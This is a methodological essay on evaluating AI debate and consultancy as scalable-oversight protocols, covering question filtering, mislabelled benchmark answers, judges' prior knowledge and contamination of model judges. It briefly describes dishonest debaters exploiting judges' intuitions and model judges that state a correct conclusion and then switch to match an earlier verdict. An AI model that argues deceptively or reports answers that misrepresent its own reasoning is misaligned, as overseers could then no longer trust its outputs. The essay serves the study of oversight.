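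Requiring repeated failures makes the labelling problem worse, because a capable judge rarely repeats a chance error, while a wrong label produces a failure almost every time. If this judge's chance errors are independent from run to run, 96% of the questions it fails three times in a row have wrong labels. Real judges also make some errors consistently, so the share would usually be lower, but the problem would remain.

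With open-ended questions, nearly every wrong label survives the filter. A model that writes its own answer is unlikely to match a mistaken official answer, whether or not it understands the question, so it usually fails and the experimenter keeps the question. If a two-option question has a wrong official answer, a judge that makes a mistake will choose that answer and pass, so the experimenter discards the question.

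### What audits have found

Michael and colleagues reviewed the judge's failures, which gives a rough check on the formula above, though they didn't select questions by those failures. Their debaters rated 3% of official answers as more wrong than right. With that share of wrong labels and a recorded accuracy of 84%, the formula predicts that about 16% of failures come from wrong labels. The researchers blamed bad questions for 13% of failures in debates and 4% in consultancies. The match for debates may be partly luck, since 13% is only about three debates and the bad questions also include any with a false premise.

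With debate, judges scored 84%, which is 16 points below a perfect score but only 8.5 points below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. If that estimate is right, doubtful questions account for nearly half of the 16-point gap.

QuALITY shows signs of the same problem. Its untimed readers rated questions as answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time in the HARD subset and 95.1% in the EASY subset. They therefore doubted HARD questions about 1.5 times as often as EASY ones, even after Pang and colleagues had removed the questions that most readers objected to.

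Humanity's Last Exam used a much stricter failure filter, accepting only questions that the models failed. In 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI research agent and human specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that they found peer-reviewed literature directly contradicting about 30% of the official answers and supporting about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the filter.

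Weak checking probably contributed too. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. A question that models could solve would therefore have passed the difficulty test if its submitted answer was wrong, and would have had a good chance of passing the review. The 29% estimate is uncertain, because a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. Scale AI ran its own check after the audit and put the error rate at 18%, which is still far more than the 3% in the table.

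An audit of programming problems found an even higher rate of flaws. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and their fixes are graded by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

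In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 struggled with. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, and the audit doesn't show how many flaws there are in the problems o3 solved every time. OpenAI had produced the set carefully in 2024, having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with faults like these. The remaining flaws were hard to notice until a much stronger model had solved most of the sound problems.

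GPQA Diamond may be reaching the same stage. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid. The best models now score 93% to 94%, so they fail 6% to 7%. If an experimenter used one of these models as a judge and kept only the questions it failed, a large share of this "hard subset" could be invalid.

### Have these problems affected published debate results?

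Nobody appears to have shown that regression to the mean accounts for a published debate result. The two best-known studies of debate on QuALITY avoid the problem in their baselines, because neither used the judge's own answers to select questions. Khan and colleagues chose questions using other people's answers, then ran the naive baseline on them. Michael and colleagues didn't run a separate baseline. They asked each judge for a probability before the debate started, and didn't use it to choose questions. In most of their tasks, Kenton and colleagues didn't select questions for difficulty.

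Studies that select questions for being too hard for the judge, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* does, are at greater risk of overstating their gains over the judge's unaided score. This would happen if the run that showed a question was too hard also supplied that score. A study that measured the unaided score in a fresh run would avoid this bias, so selecting questions this way isn't evidence of a mistake by itself.

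Comparisons between debate and consultancy are safer than comparisons with the naive baseline. If both protocols use new runs on the same questions, the judge's luck returns to normal in both, which raises their scores equally. But the comparison is biased if the experimenter chose questions because the judge had failed them under one of the protocols. For example, if the experimenter kept only questions where a consultant had fooled the judge and then tried debate on them, the comparison would favour debate even if the two protocols were equally good.

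Wrong labels have affected published results. Michael and colleagues found that some of their judges' errors came from wrong labels, which lower the scores of good judges under any protocol.

### Fresh baselines and their costs

The simplest remedy is to run the judge again on the chosen questions, without a debate, and use that score as the baseline instead of the one from the selection run. In the Beta(6,4) example, this would replace the baseline of 0% with 55%. If the judge is a model, this takes one more short response per question. The new run has to vary whatever could have caused an accidental failure, so at temperature zero the experimenter should use both option orders and several wordings of the instructions. A stricter control would also give the judge a debate about some other story, to see how much its answers change just because there is a transcript in the prompt.

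Fresh baselines are harder to collect when the judges are people, because someone who has already answered a question isn't a fresh judge of it. Khan and colleagues needed 480 judgements for a baseline on 24 questions. Each person who answers a question for the baseline also leaves one fewer person to judge a debate about it.

Another method is to run the judge several times on every question, then select questions using the first half of the runs and take the baseline from the second half. More selection runs give a better estimate of which questions are truly hard, as the table of repeated failures shows, but the baseline still has to come from separate runs. In the unstable example, the judge would score 46% in a new run even on questions it had failed three times in a row. Several runs also multiply the cost, and a strict threshold may leave too few questions. Requiring three failures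 in that example would leave only 9% of them.

Keeping questions that were failed repeatedly also raises the share with wrong labels, so the experimenter needs to check the labels after filtering, even if someone checked them before. This step usually takes the most work. OpenAI's audit took at least 828 reviews for 138 problems. For Khan and colleagues' final set of 47 questions, each about a different story, using three new readers per question would require 141 story readings. Asking debaters to rate the official answer after each debate, as Michael and colleagues did, would take less work because they have already read the story. But the debaters have just spent an hour or more defending one side, so their ratings may be less reliable than a new reader's.

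The checkers shouldn't look only at questions that judges got wrong after a debate. Suppose judges answer 84 of 100 questions correctly, and a review of the 16 errors finds three bad labels. Removing these three raises the score to 84 out of 97, or 87%, but a few of the 84 "correct" answers may also have matched bad labels. If nobody reviews the errors under consultancy too, debate's score rises by almost 3 points from the review alone. To avoid this, the checkers should work without knowing how the judges answered, and the experimenter should remove the same questions from every condition. If there are too many questions to check, a random sample that includes some the judges got right will still give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

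## How much does the judge already know?

A fresh baseline gives the judges' average accuracy, but very different judges can produce the same average. Suppose 100 judges answer a two-option question and 50 get it right. If all of them were guessing, a debate could inform or mislead every one of them. If instead 50 were sure of the right answer and 50 were sure of the wrong one, the first 50 could ignore the debate and still be marked right, while the other 50 could only improve or stay wrong.

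Judges' own knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who could consult a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual exam questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. That may be because people talk for longer about harder questions, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's when they didn't.

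This strategy can work well. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 10 that the model gets wrong (these numbers are again illustrative). With this strategy, the person will score 85 without weighing any arguments. The extra 10 points come from the person knowing things the model doesn't, so this gain will shrink as models improve.

### Three measures of prior knowledge

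Experimenters usually use a separate naive baseline to measure what judges already know, as in Khan and colleagues' study. This doesn't disturb the debate judges, but it gives only an average, so experimenters can't tell which judges changed their minds.

Another method is to ask each judge for a credence before the debate starts. The experimenter can then follow individual judges and distinguish ignorance from disagreement. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could also see the judge's credence. Carro and colleagues kept the judges' answers from the debaters.

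Experimenters can also ask about a broader topic. Before asking about American policy on supersonic airliners, Carro and colleagues asked participants whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks they haven't will probably reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The broader question only roughly identifies people likely to lean the wrong way. In the human experiments, general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time, whereas unrelated beliefs would match about half the time.

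### Judges without an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges started between 45% and 55% confident in 91% of debates. The researchers warn that they therefore didn't test debate on judges with strong prior views, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. Even these judges had intuitions that a dishonest expert could exploit. The researchers blamed this for 24% of wrong verdicts in consultancies, a slightly smaller share than in debates.

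The starting credences also let the researchers measure in bits how much judges learned. A judge who goes from 50% to 75% confidence in the right answer gains 0.58 bits, and one who drops from 50% to 5% loses 3.3 bits. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round from debates between people and 0.01 from consultancies with people. They gained an average of 0.00 bits per round from debates between GPT-4 models, although they chose the right answer 78% of the time. Their confident mistakes cancelled out their gains in other rounds. Measured by accuracy alone, these debates would appear to have taught the judges a lot.

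### Questions that mislead intuition

Some experimenters look for questions that most people find confusing or get wrong. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of conceptual physics problems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020). The puzzles have clear answers and are easy for some experts, but they confuse most people. In a well-known puzzle of this type, someone in a boat on a pond throws a rock overboard, and the solver has to say what happens to the pond's water level. The level falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the boat, but only its own volume once it sinks. Many people expect it to rise or stay the same.

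Questions like this let experimenters test whether an honest debater can overturn a wrong answer that the judge finds attractive. Early debates without fixed rules didn't go well, even with smart, motivated judges. According to a summary posted with the LessWrong copy of the write-up, the dishonest debater could avoid a difficult question by calling it ambiguous. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also propose a misleading way to solve the problem and fill it in with statements that were each true. The team responded by having both sides state their claims at the same time.

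Accuracy can rise on misleading questions without judges having found the truth. If 30% of judges are right before a debate and 50% afterwards, they may have learned something, or they may have become so confused that they guessed. Accuracy has to rise clearly above 50% to rule out guessing. Few judges start with the right answer, so the experimenter also learns little about whether debate talks people out of true beliefs. A judge who notices that the obvious answer is always wrong can also do well by always rejecting it. Mixing in questions where the obvious answer is right would prevent this.

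### Judges with views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues deliberately recruited judges who already had opinions. They chose 68 from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that earlier researchers had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

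Judges first said whether each claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and answered again. Each format had 448 sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics it was less than 5 points higher, and that gain could be due to chance. Consultants misled mainstream judges more easily. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. However, the evidence that debate's advantage differed between the two groups was weak (p = 0.13).

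The judges' knowledge of the claims varied little with their general views about the pandemic. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the claims and sceptics about 62%. Someone who believes that masks work may still not know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. So although the study tested debate on people with opposing views, many of them may have had no firm opinion about the claim they were judging.

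### Judges with little knowledge of the topic

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones). They recruited about 690 people, each of whom judged only one pair, and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. They also discarded some responses at random where too many participants in a condition held the same general belief.

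Among 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range expected by chance. Consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than debate produced.

The debate group's starting accuracy was unusually low. Judges in the study's other four conditions started at 50% to 52%. Nearly all of the initial gap between the debate and consultancy groups came from people with the false general belief, who started at 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group. If the debate group was unlucky with its first guesses, some of its 16-point gain would have happened even without the debates.

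Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. With them included, accuracy across all 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16-point gain in the smaller group.

### Did the judges learn or guess again?

Suppose 30 of 100 judges know the right answer, 30 firmly believe the wrong one, and 40 guess. On average, 50 will be right and 50 wrong. If the experimenter asks again without a debate and the guessers make new guesses, 10 of the 50 who were wrong will now be right. An experimenter who looked only at judges who started wrong would see a 20% correction rate. But another 10 will have switched from right to wrong, so overall accuracy won't change. Real judges would probably switch less often, because they remember their first answer.

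Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that some first answers were unstable. When the consultant supported a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one in 17 of 90 sessions. When it supported a right answer, the judge switched to the wrong one in 14 of 135. Nobody had argued for the answers these judges switched to. Some judges may have been changing a guess, while others may have distrusted the consultant or thought of a better argument.

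The table shows how often judges changed their answers in the two studies, calculated from the published percentages.

| Study and protocol | Started wrong | Switched to right | Started right | Switched to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 165 | 74 (45%) | 283 | 43 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 173 | 79 (46%) | 275 | 85 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
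| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues, all three groups that read a debate | 167 | 58 (35%) | 157 | 25 (16%) |

New guesses alone can't explain the debate results, because they should produce about as many switches in each direction. Across Carro and colleagues' three debate groups, 58 judges switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

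Another check is to look at the least confident judges, who are the most likely to have guessed. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, these judges corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers but abandoned only 11.8% of their right ones. If they had been guessing again, the two rates would have been similar. Going by the percentages, there were only about 30 such sessions, so the evidence is weak.

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did. Debate's advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it, partly because nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. So a report that "debate corrected 45% of wrong answers" would be accurate but misleading on its own, since consultancy corrected about the same share.

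Comparing debate with consultancy solves part of the guessing problem. If experimenters assign judges to the two protocols at random, new guesses should be about equally common in both, and comparing final scores removes their effect. This works well for Rahman and colleagues, whose two arms started within 2 points of each other, but less well for Carro and colleagues, whose arms started 10 points apart. The final scores in the Carro study, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily differ by chance. Its arms also differed in that participants chatted with the consultant but only read the debates.

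Consultancy can't show how many people would have changed their answers without hearing any arguments, because consultants persuade people too. Measuring that requires a group that answers twice with nothing relevant to read in between, which neither study had.

### When a model judge knows too much

A judge that is already right 85% of the time can improve by at most 15 points but can get worse by much more. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 started at 85% and rose to 90% after debate (p = 0.044), eliminating more than a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% with debate (p = 0.068) and from 84% to 77% with consultancy. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already above 90% and changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72% to 48%, so reading the debates seems to have removed any benefit from what it knew about these questions.

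Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. To study revision, they also gave model judges a true or false general belief in the prompt. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Its average accuracy fell to 52%, about what a judge who knows nothing would score. After debate, its accuracy was 93% with the true belief and 8% with the false one, so debate had moved it slightly further toward whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. Its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

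Unlike a person who has never learned the truth, a model with a false belief in its prompt may still know the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 could answer most of these questions correctly without the false belief. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory. A judge that kept its wrong answer may have found the honest debater unconvincing, or may just have kept to its assigned perspective.

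*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a similar problem in model judges that can investigate a case themselves. When the prompt contained an earlier verdict, proprietary models often gathered the right evidence, stated the correct conclusion, and then changed their answer to match that verdict. The final answer alone would misrepresent what such a judge had worked out.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew these details, the judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the people themselves. If the personas had reproduced people's mistaken beliefs, the judges should not have been more accurate than those people. The personas also didn't make GPT-4o agree with those people more often after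 a debate. It agreed with them 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. To learn how a model judges unfamiliar questions, an experimenter has to find questions it can't answer, because telling it to believe something false doesn't remove what it knows.

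## Could a model judge have memorised the questions or the stories?

A model judge may answer correctly because its training data contained the story, the question or both. This is called contamination. QuALITY's science-fiction stories are free on Project Gutenberg, and anyone can download most of the questions with their answers, so a recent model could easily have been trained on them.

### What the judge might have seen

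Three kinds of exposure could help a judge:

- The story. A judge that remembers the plot can answer a question it has never seen. Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4's training data probably included the stories they used.
- The question with its answer. A judge that remembers the official answer doesn't need to know the story at all. Michael and colleagues have also released their debates for other researchers to train models on, so a newer model may have read an entire debate about the question it is judging.
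- The habits of the people who wrote the questions. If QuALITY's 22 writers tended to make correct answers more cautious than wrong ones, for example, a judge trained on enough of their questions could learn to pick the cautious answer, even for a new story.

Michael and colleagues point out that contamination does no harm when GPT-4 is the debater. The debaters are supposed to be experts, and they have the full text anyway. The judge, however, is supposed to depend on what the debaters reveal.

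This matters even more when researchers use the judge's verdicts to train debaters. If the judge can already answer the question without the debate, the honest debater wins however well either side argues, so the verdicts don't reward better arguments. Michael and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest training the judge to predict human verdicts instead of official answers, but they say it is unclear whether this would fully solve it.

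In closed-book debates, memorisation by the debaters can also cause problems. A model that has memorised GPQA's answers would pass any test of whether it knows them, but it might not be able to explain the chemistry. The judge would then get a poor argument from a debater that the experimenter had counted as an expert.

### How much do models remember?

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach a language model the contents of QuALITY's texts. To find out how much models already knew, they first asked them the 4,609 questions that have published answers, without showing them the texts. They kept all four options and added the text's title and author to each question, because a question like "Where was he born?" makes no sense on its own.

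| Model | Without the text | With the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training on rewritten versions of the texts | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

In the last column, the GPT models had the whole text, while the Llama models had extracts from a search system. Guessing would score 25%.

GPT-4's 51% is well above that, but much of it may not come from memory. The best of Pang and colleagues' 2021 models scored 43% on QuALITY's test split when given only the questions and options, without the story or its title. A model can often rule out a silly option or guess from what usually happens in this kind of story. GPT-4 scored much higher when it had the text, and Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the texts were obscure enough for their purposes.

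Their training experiments also suggest that a model doesn't necessarily learn a story by training on its text. When they trained Llama 3 8B further on the original texts, its score when answering without them fell below 39.5%. Training on paraphrases worked better, but adding more paraphrases soon helped little. The best results came from training on what GPT-4 wrote about the people, places and ideas in each text, which came to about 350 times as much material as the originals. A small model may therefore learn little from an obscure story that appears in its training data only as a Gutenberg file. A story that people have summarised, reviewed and discussed is a greater risk.

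After training on rewritten texts, the model no longer needed a title to recall the material. When the researchers asked how American dentistry had changed, it gave points from one of the articles in the set, although the question didn't mention the article.

Well-known books are easier for models to recall. *NovelQA* (2024), a set of questions about whole novels, also tested models without the book. GPT-4 scored 61% on multiple-choice questions and 34% when it had to write its own answers. Claude 2.1 scored 52% and 22%. Written answers are hard to guess, so those scores are better evidence of memory, and they are high enough to make a famous novel a bad choice for a debate with a model judge.

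These scores are all for models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may remember more, especially if they are larger. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests a family of small models whose training data is public, so it is possible to check whether the answer to a factual question was in that data. Models of every size were more accurate when it was. The larger models also answered more questions correctly without help and gained less, in relative terms, from a passage containing the answer. The questions are about general facts, and facts that appear in the training data may also be easier to guess, so we can't infer from these results how well a large model remembers a 1950s short story. But they suggest that an experimenter should test every new judge instead of relying on an older model's score.

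GPQA is harder to test in this way because there is no text to remove. A score above 90% on the Diamond set could come from knowing science, remembering the answers, or both. If a model gives the official answer to a question where that answer is wrong, this suggests it memorised the answer rather than working it out. But if Epoch AI is right that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid, that is only about 16 questions. Some of these are probably ambiguous rather than wrong, and a model could also agree with a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the question's writer.

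### Why a naive baseline near 50% isn't enough

Khan and colleagues used their naive baseline partly as a check for contamination. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, so it couldn't recall most of the answers from the question alone, though it could have remembered some of them.

One reason is the small sample. The 48% appears to come from the set of 47 questions, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The true figure could be 60%, which is what a judge would score if it remembered a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest. Khan and colleagues also ran naive judges on 400 questions, which reduces the margin to about 5 points, and accuracy with debate was still significantly higher.

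A judge's average score can also hide memorisation. Suppose a judge remembers the answers to 20 of 100 questions, but gets only 30 of the other 80 right because it finds the wrong answer slightly more tempting. It scores 50%, the score expected from guessing. This could well happen with QuALITY, because experimenters choose questions that mislead hurried readers and then keep the most tempting wrong answer.

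In the naive baseline, Khan and colleagues' judge didn't get the title or any of the text, but in a debate the same judge reads up to 900 words full of characters' names and verbatim quotations. These might help it recall a story that it couldn't identify from the question alone.

The gap between 48% and Yang and colleagues' result is consistent with this. If GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed blindly, its 51% with four options would correspond to about 68% with two. Unlike Khan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues named the story. But they also included easy questions and magazine articles, kept all the weak distractors, and gave the model five worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) prints a prompt of this type, with examples about famous works such as *Les Misérables*. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

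So the idea that quotations prompt recall is only a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues found that judges did best with quotations and no arguments, but this doesn't settle the question, because quotations would help either as evidence or as reminders.

The consultancy results from Arnesen and colleagues are evidence against memorisation, at least for GPT-4-Turbo. A consultant also quotes the story, so a judge that recognised the plot should have been able to reject a false case. Yet the judge was right only 54% of the time with consultancy, and it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it rejected at most about one in seven false cases. This doesn't rule out weaker memories, which might not be enough for the judge to overrule a confident consultant but could still affect its choice between two debaters.

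A direct test would be cheap to run:

1. Ask the judge the question with only the two answers.
2. Ask again with the title and author.
3. Ask again with several quotations from the story that have nothing to do with the question, roughly as long as the quotations in a debate.
4. Compare the three scores, using new runs and both answer orders each time.

A rise in the score at the second or third step would suggest that the judge is remembering the story. The judge might also be guessing better from the tone of the passages, so the experimenter should repeat the test with stories that the judge can't have seen. If the score rises as much for those, memory isn't the explanation.

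### Which way memory biases the results

Memorisation usually makes debate look less useful than it is, because a debate can't improve the answer of a judge that has already memorised the correct one. But if the judge recalls memorised material only when it reads a transcript, the comparison with the naive baseline makes debate look more useful than it is.

Suppose a judge with no memory of the stories scores 50% alone, 65% with consultancy and 80% with debate. Now suppose the judge remembers a fifth of the answers and always trusts its memory, while its accuracy on the other questions stays the same.

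| What the judge remembers (illustrative) | Naive baseline | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage over naive | Advantage over consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 65% | 80% | 30 points | 15 points |
| A fifth of the answers, from the question alone | 60% | 72% | 84% | 24 points | 12 points |
| A fifth of the answers, but only with a transcript | 50% | 72% | 84% | 34 points | 12 points |

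In both cases with memory, accuracy after debate rises from 80% to 84%, although the debates are no better. A researcher who reports only the 84% is crediting debate with what the judge remembered. Comparing debate with consultancy is safer, because memory shrinks debate's advantage by the same amount whether or not the judge needs reminding. This assumes that both protocols prompt memories equally well. If quotations from both sides remind the judge of more than quotations from one side, the measured advantage over consultancy could also be too large.

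Memorisation is unlikely to explain the main result on QuALITY, because human judges gained as much from debate as GPT-4-Turbo did, and probably few of the humans had read the stories.

### Judges trained on the same dataset

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, can make a model a better judge, but it can also expose the judge to the test material. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. They wanted a judge that gave sensible probabilities and didn't defer to consultants, since the original model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Nearly all the available transcripts were about QuALITY stories.

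They tested only on stories that weren't in these transcripts, so the judge couldn't learn the test stories during fine-tuning. But GPT-4-Turbo may already have learned about those stories, and the judge could still learn the question writers' habits. QuALITY had 22 writers, with two for each of 381 texts, so each writer averaged about 35 texts and most of them probably wrote questions for both the training and the test stories.

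The researchers trained the judge on human verdicts, as Michael and colleagues had suggested, but they estimate that only about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. A judge that ignored the arguments and always picked the official answer would therefore have matched about 90% of the training examples. If the writers had habits that gave away the answer, training would still have strongly rewarded the judge for learning them.

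However, the debates must have influenced the judge to some extent. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved during training, although the judge and the questions stayed the same. A judge that relied only on memory or on the style of the answers would have scored the same throughout.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, this time with the official answer as the target. This target rewards the judge even more directly for learning the writers' habits. They removed the human judge's last message, which often revealed which side the judge favoured, but in describing the experiment they don't mention removing stories that also appeared in the test. The fine-tuned model became about as accurate as Claude 2.1. When they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning instead, its accuracy fell.

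The improvement may have come from learning how to judge a debate. GPT-4-Turbo became about 6 points more accurate when its prompt included a few example debates, and using more than four didn't help further. Four examples are too few to teach a model much about how 22 people write questions. But the same examples didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that was fine-tuned, so its gains may have had a different cause.

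An experimenter can check for memorisation by measuring the naive baseline on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning. If it rises from 50% to 60%, the judge has learned something about the questions. A judge that has always seen a transcript may behave oddly without one, so the experimenter can also repeat the test with a transcript about another story. Fine-tuning the judge on debates about a different dataset avoids much of the problem, although the judge may then learn less about handling quotations from fiction.

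### Checks for contamination

The easiest precaution is to tell the judge to use only the transcript. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which tests how well models understand articles in different languages, gives a similar instruction but warns that this doesn't guarantee an answer came from the article. For each model and question, the researchers also subtract the score without the article from the score with it. If a model does equally well with and without the article, a correct answer is little evidence that it read the article. A debate experimenter can do the same with transcripts, and look separately at questions that the judge always answers correctly without one.

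A completion probe tests whether a model remembers the wording of a text. The experimenter gives the model the first half of a paragraph from the middle of the story, asks it to continue, and compares the result with the original. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the story was in the training data. To check whether the model has seen the questions, the experimenter can show it a question with two of the four options and ask for the other two.

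A failed probe proves much less, because a model may know the plot without remembering the sentences, or may decline to recite them. Asking the model to summarise the story from only the title and author is a better test of whether it knows the plot. Yang and colleagues did this, then had GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims and check them against the text. A summary can still omit the detail that a debate question depends on, so the experimenter should also ask the model the question without any answer options.

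Changing the answer options tests whether the model has memorised the answer key. The experimenter first reorders the options, then rewrites them with the same meaning, and measures the naive baseline each time. A drop after reordering suggests that the model had learned the position of the answer, and a drop after rewriting suggests that it had learned the wording. The baseline can also drop because rewriting made the question harder or removed a clue that had nothing to do with memory. Neither change affects a judge that remembers the story.

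To test for that, the experimenter has to change the story. Renaming the characters and places consistently in the text, question and answers may stop a judge from recognising it, but the judge can still recognise an unusual plot. A stronger test changes the facts so that the other answer becomes correct. If the lighthouse keeper was originally waiting for his brother, the experimenter rewrites the story so that the keeper is hiding from the harbour inspector, and the debaters argue from the new version. A judge that keeps choosing the brother, even when the honest debater quotes clear evidence for the inspector, may be remembering the original.

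Such edits are hard to do well because one missed hint about the brother gives the dishonest debater real evidence. Someone has to read the whole edited story and answer the question again. The judge may also choose the brother because the dishonest debater argued well, rather than because it remembers the original story, so the experimenter needs to compare the judge's errors with those of a judge that can't know the original, such as a person who has never read it.

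Stories written after the judge's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, avoid most of these problems. The judge can't have read them, although it may have read something with a similar plot. But the experimenter has to collect new questions and have people validate them. New stories may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower naive baseline on them doesn't prove that the judge had memorised the old set. The stories stop being new when a model with a later cutoff comes out, and developers don't always say exactly when their training data ends.

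Question sets stay useful for longer if the questions are private, or if only the answers are, as in QuALITY's test split. But private questions about Gutenberg fiction would solve only part of the problem, because the judge may have been trained on the stories. Running the questions through a commercial model also sends them to its developer, who may keep a copy. And people outside the team can't check whether the official answers are right if they can't see the questions.

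## How far can these choices change the measured advantage of debate?

An experimenter could report from the same debates that debate added 0, 14.5 or 64 points, depending on which questions stay in the set and which run is used as the baseline. Suppose a set has 1,000 two-option questions of four kinds. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of question (illustrative) | Number | Naive accuracy | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
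| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known: the judge knows the answer | 400 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Guess: the judge has no idea | 400 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Misleading: the wrong answer looks better | 150 | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| Mislabelled: the official answer is wrong | 50 | 30% | 30% | 15% |

Debate lowers the score on mislabelled questions because it leads the judge to the true answer more often (85% of the time instead of 70%). Suppose also that questions of the same kind are equally hard, and that chance variation in the judge's answers is independent between runs.

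### One set of questions, several filters

The next table gives the results for different selections from this set. The naive scores all come from new runs that were not used in the selection.

| Questions used (illustrative) | Number | Naive | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus naive | Debate minus consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% | +14.5 | +9.5 |
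| Known questions only | 400 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 0 | +5.0 |
| Judge failed once | 375 | 40.9% | 52.4% | 64.1% | +23.1 | +11.7 |
| Judge failed three times in a row | 144 | 31.6% | 45.8% | 57.2% | +25.6 | +11.4 |
| Judge failed once, wrong labels removed | 340 | 42.1% | 54.7% | 69.1% | +27.1 | +14.4 |
| All, with weaker wrong answers | 1,000 | 79.0% | 78.5% | 85.0% | +6.0 | +6.5 |

The 375 questions that the judge failed once include only 20 of the 400 known ones. The share of misleading questions rises from 15% to 32%, and the share of mislabelled ones from 5% to 9%. Debate gains 23 points on these questions. That figure is correct, and rerunning everything on the same 375 questions would again give a gain of about 23 points. But it applies to questions that this judge tends to get wrong, which are a different population from the one behind the 14.5-point gain.

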